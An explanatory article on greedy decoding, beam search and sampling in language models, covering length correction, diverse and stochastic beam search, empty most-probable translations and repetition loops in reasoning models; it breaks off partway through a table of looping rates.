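# Greedy decoding and beam search: why they fail under hostile inputs and give too little variety

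## How do greedy decoding and beam search choose the next word?

Given the beginning of a text, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A separate procedure, the decoding method, turns those probabilities into an answer. Greedy decoding and beam search are two of the oldest decoding methods still in use, and both look for the text that the model rates most probable. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next piece at every step. Beam search, which goes back to a 1976 speech recognition system called Harpy, keeps several candidate texts at once and chooses between them later. Neither method uses chance, so in principle the same input always leads to the same output. The main alternative is sampling, which draws each piece at random. The choice between sampling and these two methods affects how many different answers a user can get from a model and which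 of its possible answers a safety tester will see.

### The probability of a text

The pieces are tokens: words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual size of that vocabulary at the order of 10,000 to 100,000. At each step the model computes a score $s(v)$ for every token $v$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

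$$p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{s(v)}}{\sum_u e^{s(u)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens written so far. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. The vocabulary includes an end marker, and a text is finished when the decoder picks it.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

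$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 make a text of probability 0.09. No token's probability exceeds 1, so adding a token can never raise the text's probability. Long texts have very small probabilities, so programs usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

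The mode is the most probable complete text. A text's probability measures how typical it is of the language the model has learned, so the mode is not necessarily the best text. As Aboulalaâ points out, a typical text can be incorrect.

### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding applies one rule until it reaches the end marker or a length limit:

$$\hat y_t = \arg\max_{v}\; p(v \mid x, \hat y_{<t})$$

Greedy decoding appends the most probable token to the text, then computes the probabilities again. If two tokens tie for first place, the formula does not determine which one to choose, so the program needs a tie-breaking rule. The method is crude but common. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) mention in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of ways to generate text from a trained model, that Google used greedy decoding in its first report on the Gemini models.

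Greedy decoding can miss a more probable text. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the first can be A, B or C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The best continuation of A has probability 0.4, and the best continuation of B has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding takes A and then A's best continuation, which gives a text of probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The best text that starts with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, but greedy decoding never computes this because it dropped B at the first step.

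A divides its probability among many continuations, while B puts nearly all of it on one. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) illustrate this with a toy model that translates the French *un hélicoptère* word by word. The model gives "a" a higher probability than "an", but the probability of "a" is split among "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird", while "an" can only lead to "autogyro". The most probable full translation is therefore "an autogyro", which is wrong. Greedy decoding discards "an" and gets the translation right, so missing the most probable output isn't always harmful.

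### Beam search

Beam search postpones the decision. It keeps a fixed number $k$ of partial texts, the beam width, and works as follows:

1. Start with a single partial text, the empty one, and give it the score 0.
2. Extend every partial text in the beam by every token in the vocabulary. The score of each extended text is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities.
3. Rank the extended texts and go down the list from the top. Set aside each text that ends in the end marker as finished, and put each other text in the new beam. Once the beam holds $k$ texts, drop the rest.
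4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $k$ finished texts or until the texts reach a maximum length.
5. Adjust the scores of the finished texts for length, and return the best text or the best few.

Beam search with a width of 1 is greedy decoding. With a width of 5 and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, step 2 produces 250,000 candidates at every position, and at most five of them go on to the next position.

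In the example, a beam of width 2 keeps A and B after the first token and drops C. It then compares the continuations of both. The best text from A scores 0.20 and the best from B scores 0.36, so beam search returns the one from B. This happens to be the mode, because no text that starts with C can score above 0.1.

The steps above follow the version in popular software libraries such as Hugging Face Transformers. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*, found that much research assumes a different version, in which finished texts stay in the beam, compete with unfinished texts for places and can still drop out. That version stops only when every text in the beam is finished. The choice of version changed results, so a paper that reports only "beam search, width 5" doesn't fully describe its method. On XSum, a collection of news articles with very short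 summaries, the library version scored 34.4 on a measure of overlap with human summaries, greedy decoding 34.3 and the other version 33.1. On translation from English into Polish, the other version scored higher than the library version, 52.7 to 52.1 (on a different scale).

### Correcting for length

Step 5 is there because every further token adds a negative number, or at best zero, to the score. Plain beam search therefore favours short texts. The simplest remedy, length normalisation, divides a text's score by its number of tokens. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), which describes the system that Google built for its translation service, uses a gentler divisor for a text of $|y|$ tokens:

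$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{lp(y)}, \qquad lp(y) = \frac{(5+|y|)^{\alpha}}{(5+1)^{\alpha}}$$

The full formula also rewards translations for covering the whole source sentence. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the length correction. Murray and Chiang found that a third remedy, adding a fixed reward for each word, also works well.

The choice of length correction can decide which text beam search prefers. Suppose a five-token text has a log probability of −5 and a ten-token text has −6. Without correction, the shorter text wins. Dividing by length gives −1.0 for the shorter text and −0.6 for the longer one, so the longer one wins. It also wins under Google's formula with $\alpha = 0.6$, by −3.46 to −3.68. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the value Google's engineers chose for their experiments, the shorter text wins by −4.51 to −5.00. With a length correction, beam search looks for the text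 with the best corrected score instead of the mode.

### Why neither method is sure to find the mode

Greedy decoding and beam search both discard partial texts before seeing how they would continue, and neither goes back. A wider beam discards less, but it can't keep everything, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different texts of twenty tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, therefore treat the search for the most probable text as intractable for the usual kinds of model. But Welleck and colleagues cite work on machine translation in which Stahlberg and Byrne found the most probable text with an exact search that combined beam search and depth-first search.

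Beam search is not guaranteed to find a more probable text than greedy decoding. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, write that it consistently finds more probable outputs, and that seems fair as a description of what happens in practice. But suppose we change the example so that A's best continuation has probability 0.3 and B has two continuations of 0.5 each. After two tokens, the candidates from B each have probability 0.20 and the best from A has 0.15, so a beam of width 2 drops A. Suppose also that A's best continuation leads to a third token that is certain, while each text from B has ten equally probable third tokens. Greedy decoding then ends with a text of probability 0.15, and beam search with one of 0.02.

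### Sampling

Sampling replaces "take the most probable token" with a random draw:

$$y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Sampling picks a token with probability 0.3 in 30% of draws, and it produces each whole text with the probability the model assigns to it. In the original A/B/C example, sampling would return the 0.36 text in 36% of runs, the greedy text in 20%, and other texts in 44%. Holtzman and colleagues blame the incoherence of purely sampled text on the tail, the tens of thousands of tokens with very small probabilities. Each is rare, but their probabilities add up. If unsuitable tokens together hold 2% of the probability at every step, a text of 200 tokens has a 98% chance of containing at least one.

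### Temperature

Temperature is a number $\tau$ by which the decoder divides all scores before it applies the softmax:

$$q(v) = \frac{e^{s(v)/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{s(u)/\tau}}$$

Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use an example of three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0, for which the formula gives these probabilities:

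| Temperature | Token with score 3 | Token with score 2 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |

As $\tau$ approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is why "temperature 0" means greedy decoding. (The formula is undefined at exactly 0, so programs treat that setting as a special case.) Ji and colleagues derive both methods from one objective, which is to choose the distribution $q$ that maximises the average score plus $\tau$ times the entropy of $q$, a measure of how spread out it is. The solution is greedy decoding when $\tau$ is 0 and the formula above when $\tau$ is positive. The objective covers only one token at a time, so lowering the temperature leads towards the greedy text, which has probability 0.20 in the A/B/C example, rather than towards the mode.

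### Top-p sampling

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, cuts off the tail. Holtzman and colleagues introduced it. At each step the decoder finds the smallest set of tokens $V^{(p)}$ whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, sets all other tokens to zero, and rescales the rest:

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{u \in V^{(p)}} p(u \mid x, y_{<t})} \quad \text{for } v \in V^{(p)}$$

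In the middle row of the table, the first two tokens have a combined probability of 0.965. With $p = 0.9$, the decoder therefore drops the third token and samples from the other two with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. The size of the set depends on the shape of the distribution, and Holtzman and colleagues report that it tends to range from one token to a thousand. When a single token has probability $p$ or more, the set contains only that token, so top-p sampling makes the same choice as greedy decoding.

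### Three kinds of difficult input

Claims about a decoding method's robustness can refer to quite different situations. The mildest is a noisy or altered input, such as one with a typing error, a new layout, or an irrelevant passage in the context. Nobody has chosen the alteration to cause a failure, so the relevant measure is how often the output gets worse on average. Wang and colleagues note that even slight differences in a prompt's wording can change a model's performance considerably.

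An opponent who designs the input is a harder case, because average performance is no longer a useful measure. Even if 99 out of 100 rewordings leave an answer unharmed, so that a careless typist rarely notices a problem, an opponent will look for the one that causes harm and use it. If that adversarial input works once against greedy decoding, it will work every time, as long as the model and the software stay the same.

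Some opponents may also ask many times, and for them one bad answer in a thousand can be enough. Repeating a prompt doesn't help them against greedy decoding, which gives the same answer each time, but sampling draws a new answer on every attempt. A decoder can therefore look safe against one kind of opponent and weak against another.

### Two kinds of diversity

"Diversity" can mean variety within one text or variety among several outputs for the same prompt. A text lacks the first kind when it falls into repetition instead of using new words, a known weakness of greedy decoding and beam search. The second kind matters to a user who wants alternative solutions or a choice of summaries.

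Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, measure variety within a text separately from variety among outputs. One of their measures for a single text classes it as repetitive if a phrase of at least two words repeats three or more times, continuing to the end of the text. They measure variety among outputs with Self-BLEU, which scores each output by how much its wording overlaps with all the others, so a high score means the outputs are alike. Because Self-BLEU compares wording, two paraphrases of the same idea can count as diverse.

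A decoder can have one kind of variety without the other. One that returns the same richly worded poem on every run has variety within the text but none among its outputs, while one that gets stuck in a different loop each time has the opposite. Greedy decoding never has variety among its outputs, because it always produces the same text for a given prompt. Beam search can return as many texts as its beam is wide, but they tend to be similar, so researchers have designed variants such as diverse beam search to make them differ more.

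## Why are the results of beam search so alike?

Beam search returns similar texts because it ranks each partial text by its own probability, without considering how much the texts have in common. A probable opening usually has several probable continuations, and beam search counts each one as a separate candidate. These continuations can fill the whole beam, and the search then drops every text with a different opening.

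Suppose a text consists of an opening and an ending. Opening P has probability 0.6, and its four endings have probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Opening Q has probability 0.4, and its four endings have 0.25 each. A beam of width 3 keeps both openings after the first step and then has eight complete texts to rank:

| Text | Probability of each |
|---|---|
| P with one of its three likelier endings | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
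| Q with any of its four endings | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 |
| P with its least likely ending | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |

All three texts that beam search keeps begin with P, even though Q has 40% of the probability. With three independent samples, there would be a 78% chance that at least one began with Q.

A beam of width 4 would let in one text from Q, so a wider beam helps a little. But longer texts give the crowding more chances to happen. If one of the three survivors has much better continuations than the other two, those continuations fill the beam, and all the texts in it then share an even longer beginning. *Diverse Beam Search* (Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports this pattern in image captions, which were the same for most of their length and varied slightly near the end.

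### Near-duplicates in translation and dialogue

Similar candidates were a practical problem for early neural translation systems. Li and Jurafsky (2016), in *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to produce a long list of candidate translations with beam search and then reorder it by other criteria, such as how well a second model could predict the source sentence from the translation. This only works if the candidates differ. With a beam width of 200, their English–German system produced about 2,500 finished candidates per sentence, but most differed only in punctuation or small changes in word form.

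Their remedy penalises siblings, meaning partial texts that extend the same parent. The decoder ranks the extensions of each parent from most to least probable and subtracts a penalty that grows with the rank $k'$:

$$\hat S(y_{1:t}) = \log p(y_{1:t} \mid x) - \gamma k'$$

In the P/Q example, the third text from P has a log probability of −1.71 and the best text from Q has −2.30. With $\gamma = 1$, the third text from P falls to −4.71 because it ranks third among its siblings, while the best text from Q falls only to −3.30. The beam then keeps two texts from P and one from Q. Any $\gamma$ above about 0.29 is enough to keep a text from Q in the beam.

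Li and Jurafsky measured diversity as the number of different words in a list divided by the total number of tokens. The penalty raised it from 0.54% to 0.95%, and raised the same measure for word pairs from 1.55% to 2.84%. These percentages are low partly because the lists are long, and thousands of translations of one sentence have to reuse words. Translation quality after reordering also rose slightly. Their basic English–German model went from 15.4 to 15.8 on BLEU, a 0–100 score for overlap with human translations.

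Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation*, applied the same penalty to film dialogue. In one example, a character asks why the others can't just believe them. All five replies from ordinary beam search were versions of "it's not like we're going to be together forever", with changes such as "gonna" for "going to". With the penalty, the list also included a confession of being a bad person and a suggestion to go to the police.

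The problem was worse for long replies. The penalty raised BLEU by 19% when the reference reply had more than 16 words, but by only 2.5% when it had six or fewer. The scores were tiny in both cases (0.89 to 1.06 for the long replies), so these percentages call for caution. Li and colleagues suspect that a short reply leaves so few possibilities that an ordinary beam already covers them well. In translation, the penalty alone did not change the BLEU score, which stayed at 19.8. They attribute this to the model's low uncertainty about the next word, which meant that ordinary beam search missed little.

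### Diverse beam search

The sibling penalty only discourages texts with the same parent. Two texts with different parents can still continue with the same words. Diverse beam search, which Vijayakumar and colleagues introduced, instead compares the texts directly. It divides a beam of width $k$ into $G$ groups of equal size and makes later groups pay for repeating the choices of earlier ones:

1. At each position, the first group takes one ordinary beam search step, with no penalty.
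2. The second group scores its possible extensions, but subtracts a penalty from any token that the first group has just chosen at the same position.
3. The third group does the same with the choices of the first two groups, and so on until every group has moved forward by one token.
4. The groups move to the next position and repeat the process. At the end, the decoder collects the finished texts from all groups.

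In the simplest version, the score of an extension in group $g$ is

$$\text{score}_g(y_{1:t}) = \log p(y_{1:t} \mid x) - \lambda\, n_g(y_t)$$

where $n_g(y_t)$ is the number of times that earlier groups chose the token $y_t$ at position $t$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With a single group this is ordinary beam search.

Suppose we run the P/Q example with three groups of one text each and $\lambda = 0.5$, and treat each opening and ending as a single token. Group 1 chooses P because its log probability (−0.51) is higher than Q's (−0.92). For group 2, the penalty lowers P's score to −1.01, so group 2 chooses Q. For group 3, both openings are penalized, and P wins with −1.01 against Q's −1.42. At the next position, group 1 takes one of P's likelier endings and group 2 takes an ending of Q. Group 1's ending is now penalized, so group 3 takes another of P's. The result is two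 texts from P and one from Q. With $\lambda = 0.2$, all three groups would have chosen P, the third by a very narrow margin.

The penalty therefore needs tuning. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that values between 0.2 and 0.8 worked for most tasks, while very high values overrode the model's probabilities and produced ungrammatical text. The extra computation is small. Group 2 can work on one position while group 1 works on the next, so a text of $T$ tokens takes $T + G$ time steps. With 20 tokens and five groups, this takes 25 steps, compared with 100 for five separate searches run one after another.

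A less obvious drawback is that each group searches with a narrower beam. In a search of width 20 with five groups, the first group is an ordinary beam search of width 4. Vijayakumar and colleagues got their best results with one text per group, where the first group does greedy decoding.

In their tests this narrowness did little harm. They measured caption quality with SPICE, which checks whether a caption mentions the same objects, attributes and relations as human captions do. On COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, diverse beam search with a width of 20 raised the top caption's score from 16.27 to 16.78 and the score of the best of the 20 captions from 27.34 to 28.09. It also more than doubled the number of different four-word sequences, adjusted for length. On a second collection, PASCAL-50S, it found more probable captions than ordinary beam search, with an average log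 probability of −6.53 for the top caption against −6.91. Near-copies can therefore also make beam search miss more probable text, because they take up places that a better opening could have used.

Human judges preferred the captions from diverse beam search 60% of the time overall. They were evenly split on simple images, such as a close-up of a cat, but preferred the diverse captions 83% of the time for the most complex images. This is what we would expect if beam search loses good descriptions, because a picture with many objects has more of them to lose.

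### Stochastic beam search

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, instead added randomness to the scores. Their method relies on a property of Gumbel noise, which a program can generate as $-\log(-\log U)$, where $U$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. If we add independent Gumbel noise to the log probability of every possible text, the text with the highest total is an exact random sample from the model. The $k$ texts with the highest totals are $k$ samples without replacement, meaning that each draw removes the chosen text from the pool and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

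No program can add noise to every possible text, so stochastic beam search builds the noisy scores from the beginning of the text onwards. It draws noisy scores for all extensions of a partial text, then adjusts them so that the highest one equals the parent's noisy score. It keeps the $k$ partial texts with the highest noisy scores and repeats. The adjustment makes each partial text's noisy score equal to the highest noisy score among its completions. The decoder can therefore drop everything outside the top $k$ without losing any of the $k$ complete texts with the highest noisy scores, whereas ordinary beam search can lose the most probable texts.

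The adjustment also solves a problem with a simpler method, which runs beam search but picks the survivors at random at each step. Under that method, an unlikely opening has to survive a new random draw at every token, so it reaches the end far less often than its probability warrants. In stochastic beam search, a favorable draw for an opening carries over to its continuations.

In the P/Q example with three texts, stochastic beam search returns at least one text from Q about 88% of the time, compared with 78% for three independent samples, because independent samples can repeat a text from P. Stochastic beam search takes about as much computation as drawing $k$ ordinary samples, plus some work to manage the beam. When a few texts hold most of the probability, ordinary sampling can need many more than $k$ draws to find $k$ different texts.

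A higher temperature flattens the distribution, which gives more variety but also more poor texts. Kool and colleagues compared their method with beam search, ordinary sampling and diverse beam search in translation, and report that it produced varied translations of good quality. They also pointed out that the quality of such lists is usually judged by the best text alone, so a list with one good translation and many random sentences would score well on both quality and diversity. They therefore reported the average quality of the list too.

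### What variety costs

*Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models* (Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues, 2019) tested many of these ideas side by side. Each method produced ten replies to each of 100 lines of film dialogue and ten captions for each of 5,000 images. Three people judged whether each reply was fluent, adequate as an answer, and interesting. The table gives the average of these yes-or-no ratings and the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of tokens.

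| Method | Fluent | Adequate | Interesting | Different word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 0.950 | 0.621 | 0.336 | 0.45 |
| Beam search with a token penalty | 0.923 | 0.599 | 0.366 | 0.37 |
| Clustered beam search | 0.936 | 0.582 | 0.381 | 0.46 |
| Iterative beam search | 0.903 | 0.520 | 0.335 | 0.74 |
| Beam search, width 100, then clustering | 0.944 | 0.599 | 0.346 | 0.70 |
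| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 0.758 | 0.399 | 0.388 | 0.80 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.550 | 0.303 | 0.386 | 0.87 |

Clustered beam search sorts the candidates at each step into groups with similar word meanings and keeps the best of each group. Iterative beam search runs the search five times and keeps each run from exploring partial texts that earlier runs explored. The method with a beam width of 100 first produces a large set of sentences, then groups similar ones and picks ten from the groups.

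Sampling at temperature 1 nearly doubled the share of distinct word pairs compared with ordinary beam search, but it halved the share of adequate replies. Captions showed the same trade-off. The average SPICE score, here on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.194 with beam search to 0.133 with sampling at temperature 1. Even the best of the ten sampled captions scored lower on average, at 0.247 against 0.283 for the best beam search caption.

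The wide search followed by clustering did much better. It lost almost no fluency and little adequacy, yet raised the share of different word pairs from 0.45 to 0.70. However, it needs more computation, because the search must extend ten times as many texts at every step and the clustering needs another model to represent the meaning of each sentence. Ippolito and colleagues therefore recommend drawing the large set by sampling instead.

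The token penalty lowered the share of different word pairs, but this is weak evidence against diverse beam search as Vijayakumar and colleagues designed it, because the version in this comparison had no groups. It compared each candidate with the texts that the beam had held one step earlier, so two candidates could choose the same new word without a penalty for matching each other. Ippolito and colleagues also took each method's settings from its original paper and warn that some of the differences may come from those settings.

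### A change of meaning or only of wording?

Most of these methods act on wording. The simplest penalty in diverse beam search applies when two groups choose the same token at the same position, so using a synonym avoids it, as does inserting one word that shifts the rest of the sentence. "A bus is parked at a bus stop" and "There is a bus at the stop" would count as diverse. Vijayakumar and colleagues also tried extending the penalty to words with similar meanings. This version beat ordinary beam search, but the simplest penalty gave the best captions.

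*Determinantal Beam Search* (2021), a later method, has the same limitation. It chooses the surviving candidates as a set, using a matrix with each candidate's own score on the diagonal and the similarities between candidates elsewhere. For two candidates with scores $a$ and $b$ and similarity $c$, the quantity to maximise is the determinant $ab - c^2$, which falls as the two become more alike. If all similarities are zero, the method reduces to ordinary beam search. In translation it produced more varied sets with a minimal loss of BLEU, but it too measured similarity by wording, since it counted shared sequences of text.

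Some results do suggest a change of meaning. When Vijayakumar and colleagues had a model ask questions about photographs, ordinary beam search gave similarly worded questions, while diverse beam search gave questions about different details of the picture. The dialogue lists from Li and colleagues went from five versions of one idea to several distinct ideas. But these are selected examples, and the papers' diversity scores count words and phrases, so neither can show how often the meaning changes.

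The ratings collected by Ippolito and colleagues add to this doubt. They expected replies to become more interesting as the diversity scores rose, but found no such relationship. In the table, iterative beam search has far more different word pairs than ordinary beam search, but its replies are no more interesting. Clustered beam search, which takes word meaning into account, produces more interesting replies with almost the same share of different word pairs. This is only one comparison on 100 prompts, but it suggests that a user who wants different ideas should compare meanings directly instead of relying on a penalty for repeated words.

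### How far beam search is still in use

The experiments with the sibling penalty and diverse beam search, and the ten-output comparison, used models that are small and old by 2026 standards. The crowding follows from the selection rule, so it can occur with any model, but the effect may be larger or smaller in a current large model.

Recent accounts agree that beam search now has a narrower role. Wang and colleagues write that it performs well where the length of the output is fairly predictable, as in translation and summarisation, and is less suitable for dialogue and stories. Aboulalaâ adds speech recognition to the suitable tasks and writes that conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026. He gives neither a source nor usage figures for this claim. The results above make it plausible, but it covers only chat and creative writing and does not imply that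 beam search has gone out of use altogether.

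## Why is the most probable text often bad text?

Greedy decoding and beam search can produce bad text because of a search error or a model error. A search error occurs when the decoder misses the mode, which is the most probable text. A model error occurs when the model gives a worse text a higher probability than a better one. A wider beam can repair only search errors. If the mode is bad, a more thorough search is more likely to find it. In the helicopter example, the model makes an error by giving "an autogyro" a higher probability than the correct translation, and greedy decoding gets the translation right only because it makes a search error.

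Beam search examines very few of the possible texts, but *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, notes that search errors do not necessarily explain most bad translations. Even a model without any errors can have a most probable text that looks nothing like ordinary text.

### A biased coin

If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, heads is the more probable result of every throw, so the most probable sequence of 100 throws is 100 heads. Greedy decoding and beam search would both find this sequence. But its probability is $0.6^{100}$, or about $7 \times 10^{-23}$, so in practice it never occurs. A typical run has about 60 heads, and 97% of runs have between 50 and 70.

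Suppose a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is flipped 100 times. The most probable sequence, or mode, is 100 heads. Any particular sequence with 60 heads is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ such sequences, and together they have a probability of 8%. Almost all of the probability belongs to sequences other than the mode.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best way to guess each throw is to say "heads" every time. That guess is right 60 times in 100 on average, while random guesses in the coin's own proportions are right only 52 times. But 100 heads in a row is a very poor imitation of the coin. Greedy decoding imitates writing poorly in the same way, because it always chooses the most probable word, even where people would choose that word only six times out of ten.

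The problem shrinks as the outcome becomes more predictable. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.999, a run of 100 heads has a probability of 90%, so the most probable sequence is also the typical one. We should therefore expect the most probable text to be worse in a story than in a translation, where the source sentence leaves less freedom, although translation turned out to have a different problem.

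### Wider beams and empty translations

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested different beam widths on eight language pairs. In older statistical systems, widening the beam typically improved translations, though by less and less. In the neural systems, quality rose at first and then fell in almost all cases. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Dividing scores by translation length moved the best width to between 30 and 50 for most pairs, but quality still dropped beyond that. The main cause was that wider beams produced shorter translations. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) named this effect the "beam search curse" and reports that many researchers saw quality fall at widths beyond 5 or 10.

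Wider beams also produced more copies of the source sentence. Some training examples contain such a copy instead of a translation. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) measured how often their English–French system reproduced this mistake. The rate was 2.6% with greedy decoding and 3.5% with a beam width of 20. They then added copies to the training data of an English–German system. With 10% copies, accuracy fell by more than half at every beam width except 1. This is probably because the beginning of a copy is improbable, but the rest is easy to predict after the first few words. A wide beam can keep the improbable beginning long enough to reach the predictable part.

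To separate search errors from model errors, one has to know the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found it for all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set. Because every further token lowers a text's probability, their method can discard most partial texts early:

1. Run beam search and take the log probability of its best text as the bound.
2. Follow one partial text at a time to its end before going back to try another. At each step, try the end marker first.
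3. Abandon a partial text as soon as its log probability falls below the bound.
4. Whenever a finished text beats the bound, use its log probability as the new bound. The best text at the end of the search is the mode.

The results were startling:

| Decoder | BLEU | Length compared with the human translation | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
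| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Greedy decoding and beam search gave usable results because they usually failed to find the most probable translation. Even with a beam width of 100, beam search missed it for 53.6% of sentences.

An empty translation can be the most probable one because it consists of a single token, the end marker. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens and an end marker, each with a probability of 0.6. Its total probability is $0.6^{21}$, or about 0.00002. If the end marker has a probability of only 0.0001 at the first position, the empty translation is nearly five times as probable as the good one. Greedy decoding never chooses it, because many other first tokens have a higher probability. A narrow beam drops it for the same reason,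 while a very wide beam may keep it. The problem is worst for long sentences, and the most probable translation was empty for almost all source sentences of more than 40 tokens.

When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty translations by requiring at least a quarter of the source's length, many translations were still less than half as long as the source. But when they fixed the length to that of beam search's output, exact search and beam search both scored 37.0 BLEU on the part of the test set tested. The harm therefore came from comparing texts of different lengths. Length normalisation brought exact search's translations back to about the right length, but they scored 36.4, slightly below ordinary beam search's 37.0.

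These are old, specialised translation systems, and the share of empty modes varied between them. It was 25.8% for a larger, heavily optimised one. The experiment shows that a useful model can have a worthless mode, but not how often this happens in current models.

### Bland and repetitive text

Holtzman and colleagues studied open-ended writing using GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model with 762 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They gave it the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method.

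One of their measures was perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\text{perplexity}(y) = p(y \mid x)^{-1/T}$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices between four equally probable tokens. In the coin example, 100 heads has a perplexity of 1.67 and a run with 60 heads has 1.96. In real text, the gap was much larger:

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts that ended in a repeating phrase | Self-BLEU (higher means more alike) |
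|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% | 0.31 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | 0.50 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | 0.44 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.28 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.35 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.32 |

A perplexity of 1.50 corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of about 67%, and the human texts' 12.38 to about 8%. Greedy decoding and beam search therefore produced far too predictable text. Sampling at temperature 1 produced text that was too unpredictable, and top-p sampling came closest to the human texts.

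Beam search repeats less than greedy decoding, but Holtzman and colleagues warn that wider beams repeat less largely because they produce shorter texts. At widths of 64 and above, GPT-2 Large stopped immediately after one of their prompts, a news report about English-speaking unicorns, much like the empty translations. At a width of 32, it kept repeating the name of a Mexican university.

Holtzman and colleagues found that the model gave human text a much lower probability per token than the beam search output. They therefore rejected the explanation that beam search had failed to find better, more probable text. They suggested that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing regularly contains words that are hard to predict. They also doubted that larger models trained with the same objective would solve the problem.

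The case against greedy decoding and beam search is based on these statistics and on example texts, because the results table gives the score combining human ratings and statistics only for sampling methods. Later models have also become less repetitive. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found less repetition as models grew and their instruction data improved, and several ordinary chat models in the paper's own tests repeated themselves very little. But the paper is mainly about newer reasoning models, in which the problem has returned.

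### How a loop forms

A repetition loop develops in four steps:

1. The decoder writes a phrase because each of its tokens was the most probable one at the time.
2. A little later, the text reaches a point where the same phrase could follow again. The phrase now stands in the context, and this makes it more probable than before.
3. Greedy decoding takes the phrase again. The context now contains it twice, and its probability rises further.
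4. The alternatives become less and less probable. The phrase continues until the text reaches its length limit.

Holtzman and colleagues observed this feedback for the vast majority of the phrases they tested, including randomly chosen ones. Greedy decoding cannot leave a loop while the loop's next token remains the most probable, whether its probability is 51% or 99%. Once the repeated phrase fills the model's entire context, each repetition starts from the same input, so a deterministic method must continue the loop.

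Sampling can escape the loop, but it has to do so early. Suppose the chance of leaving is 30% after the first repetition and falls by two thirds with each further one. The sampler then has about a 60% chance of staying in the loop forever. If the chance of leaving stayed at 10%, the sampler would have an 88% chance of escaping within 20 repetitions.

Beam search keeps alternatives, but they are rarely more probable than a well-established loop. If each token in the loop has a probability of 0.99, the next 50 tokens have a combined probability of 0.61. Fifty tokens of human text at a perplexity of 12.38 have a combined probability of about $10^{-55}$. Searching through more candidates doesn't help here because the loop is the more probable text.

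### Loops in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long worked solution before it gives its answer. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 words appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0 the rates were as follows (the number before B gives the parameters in billions):

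| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Llama 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
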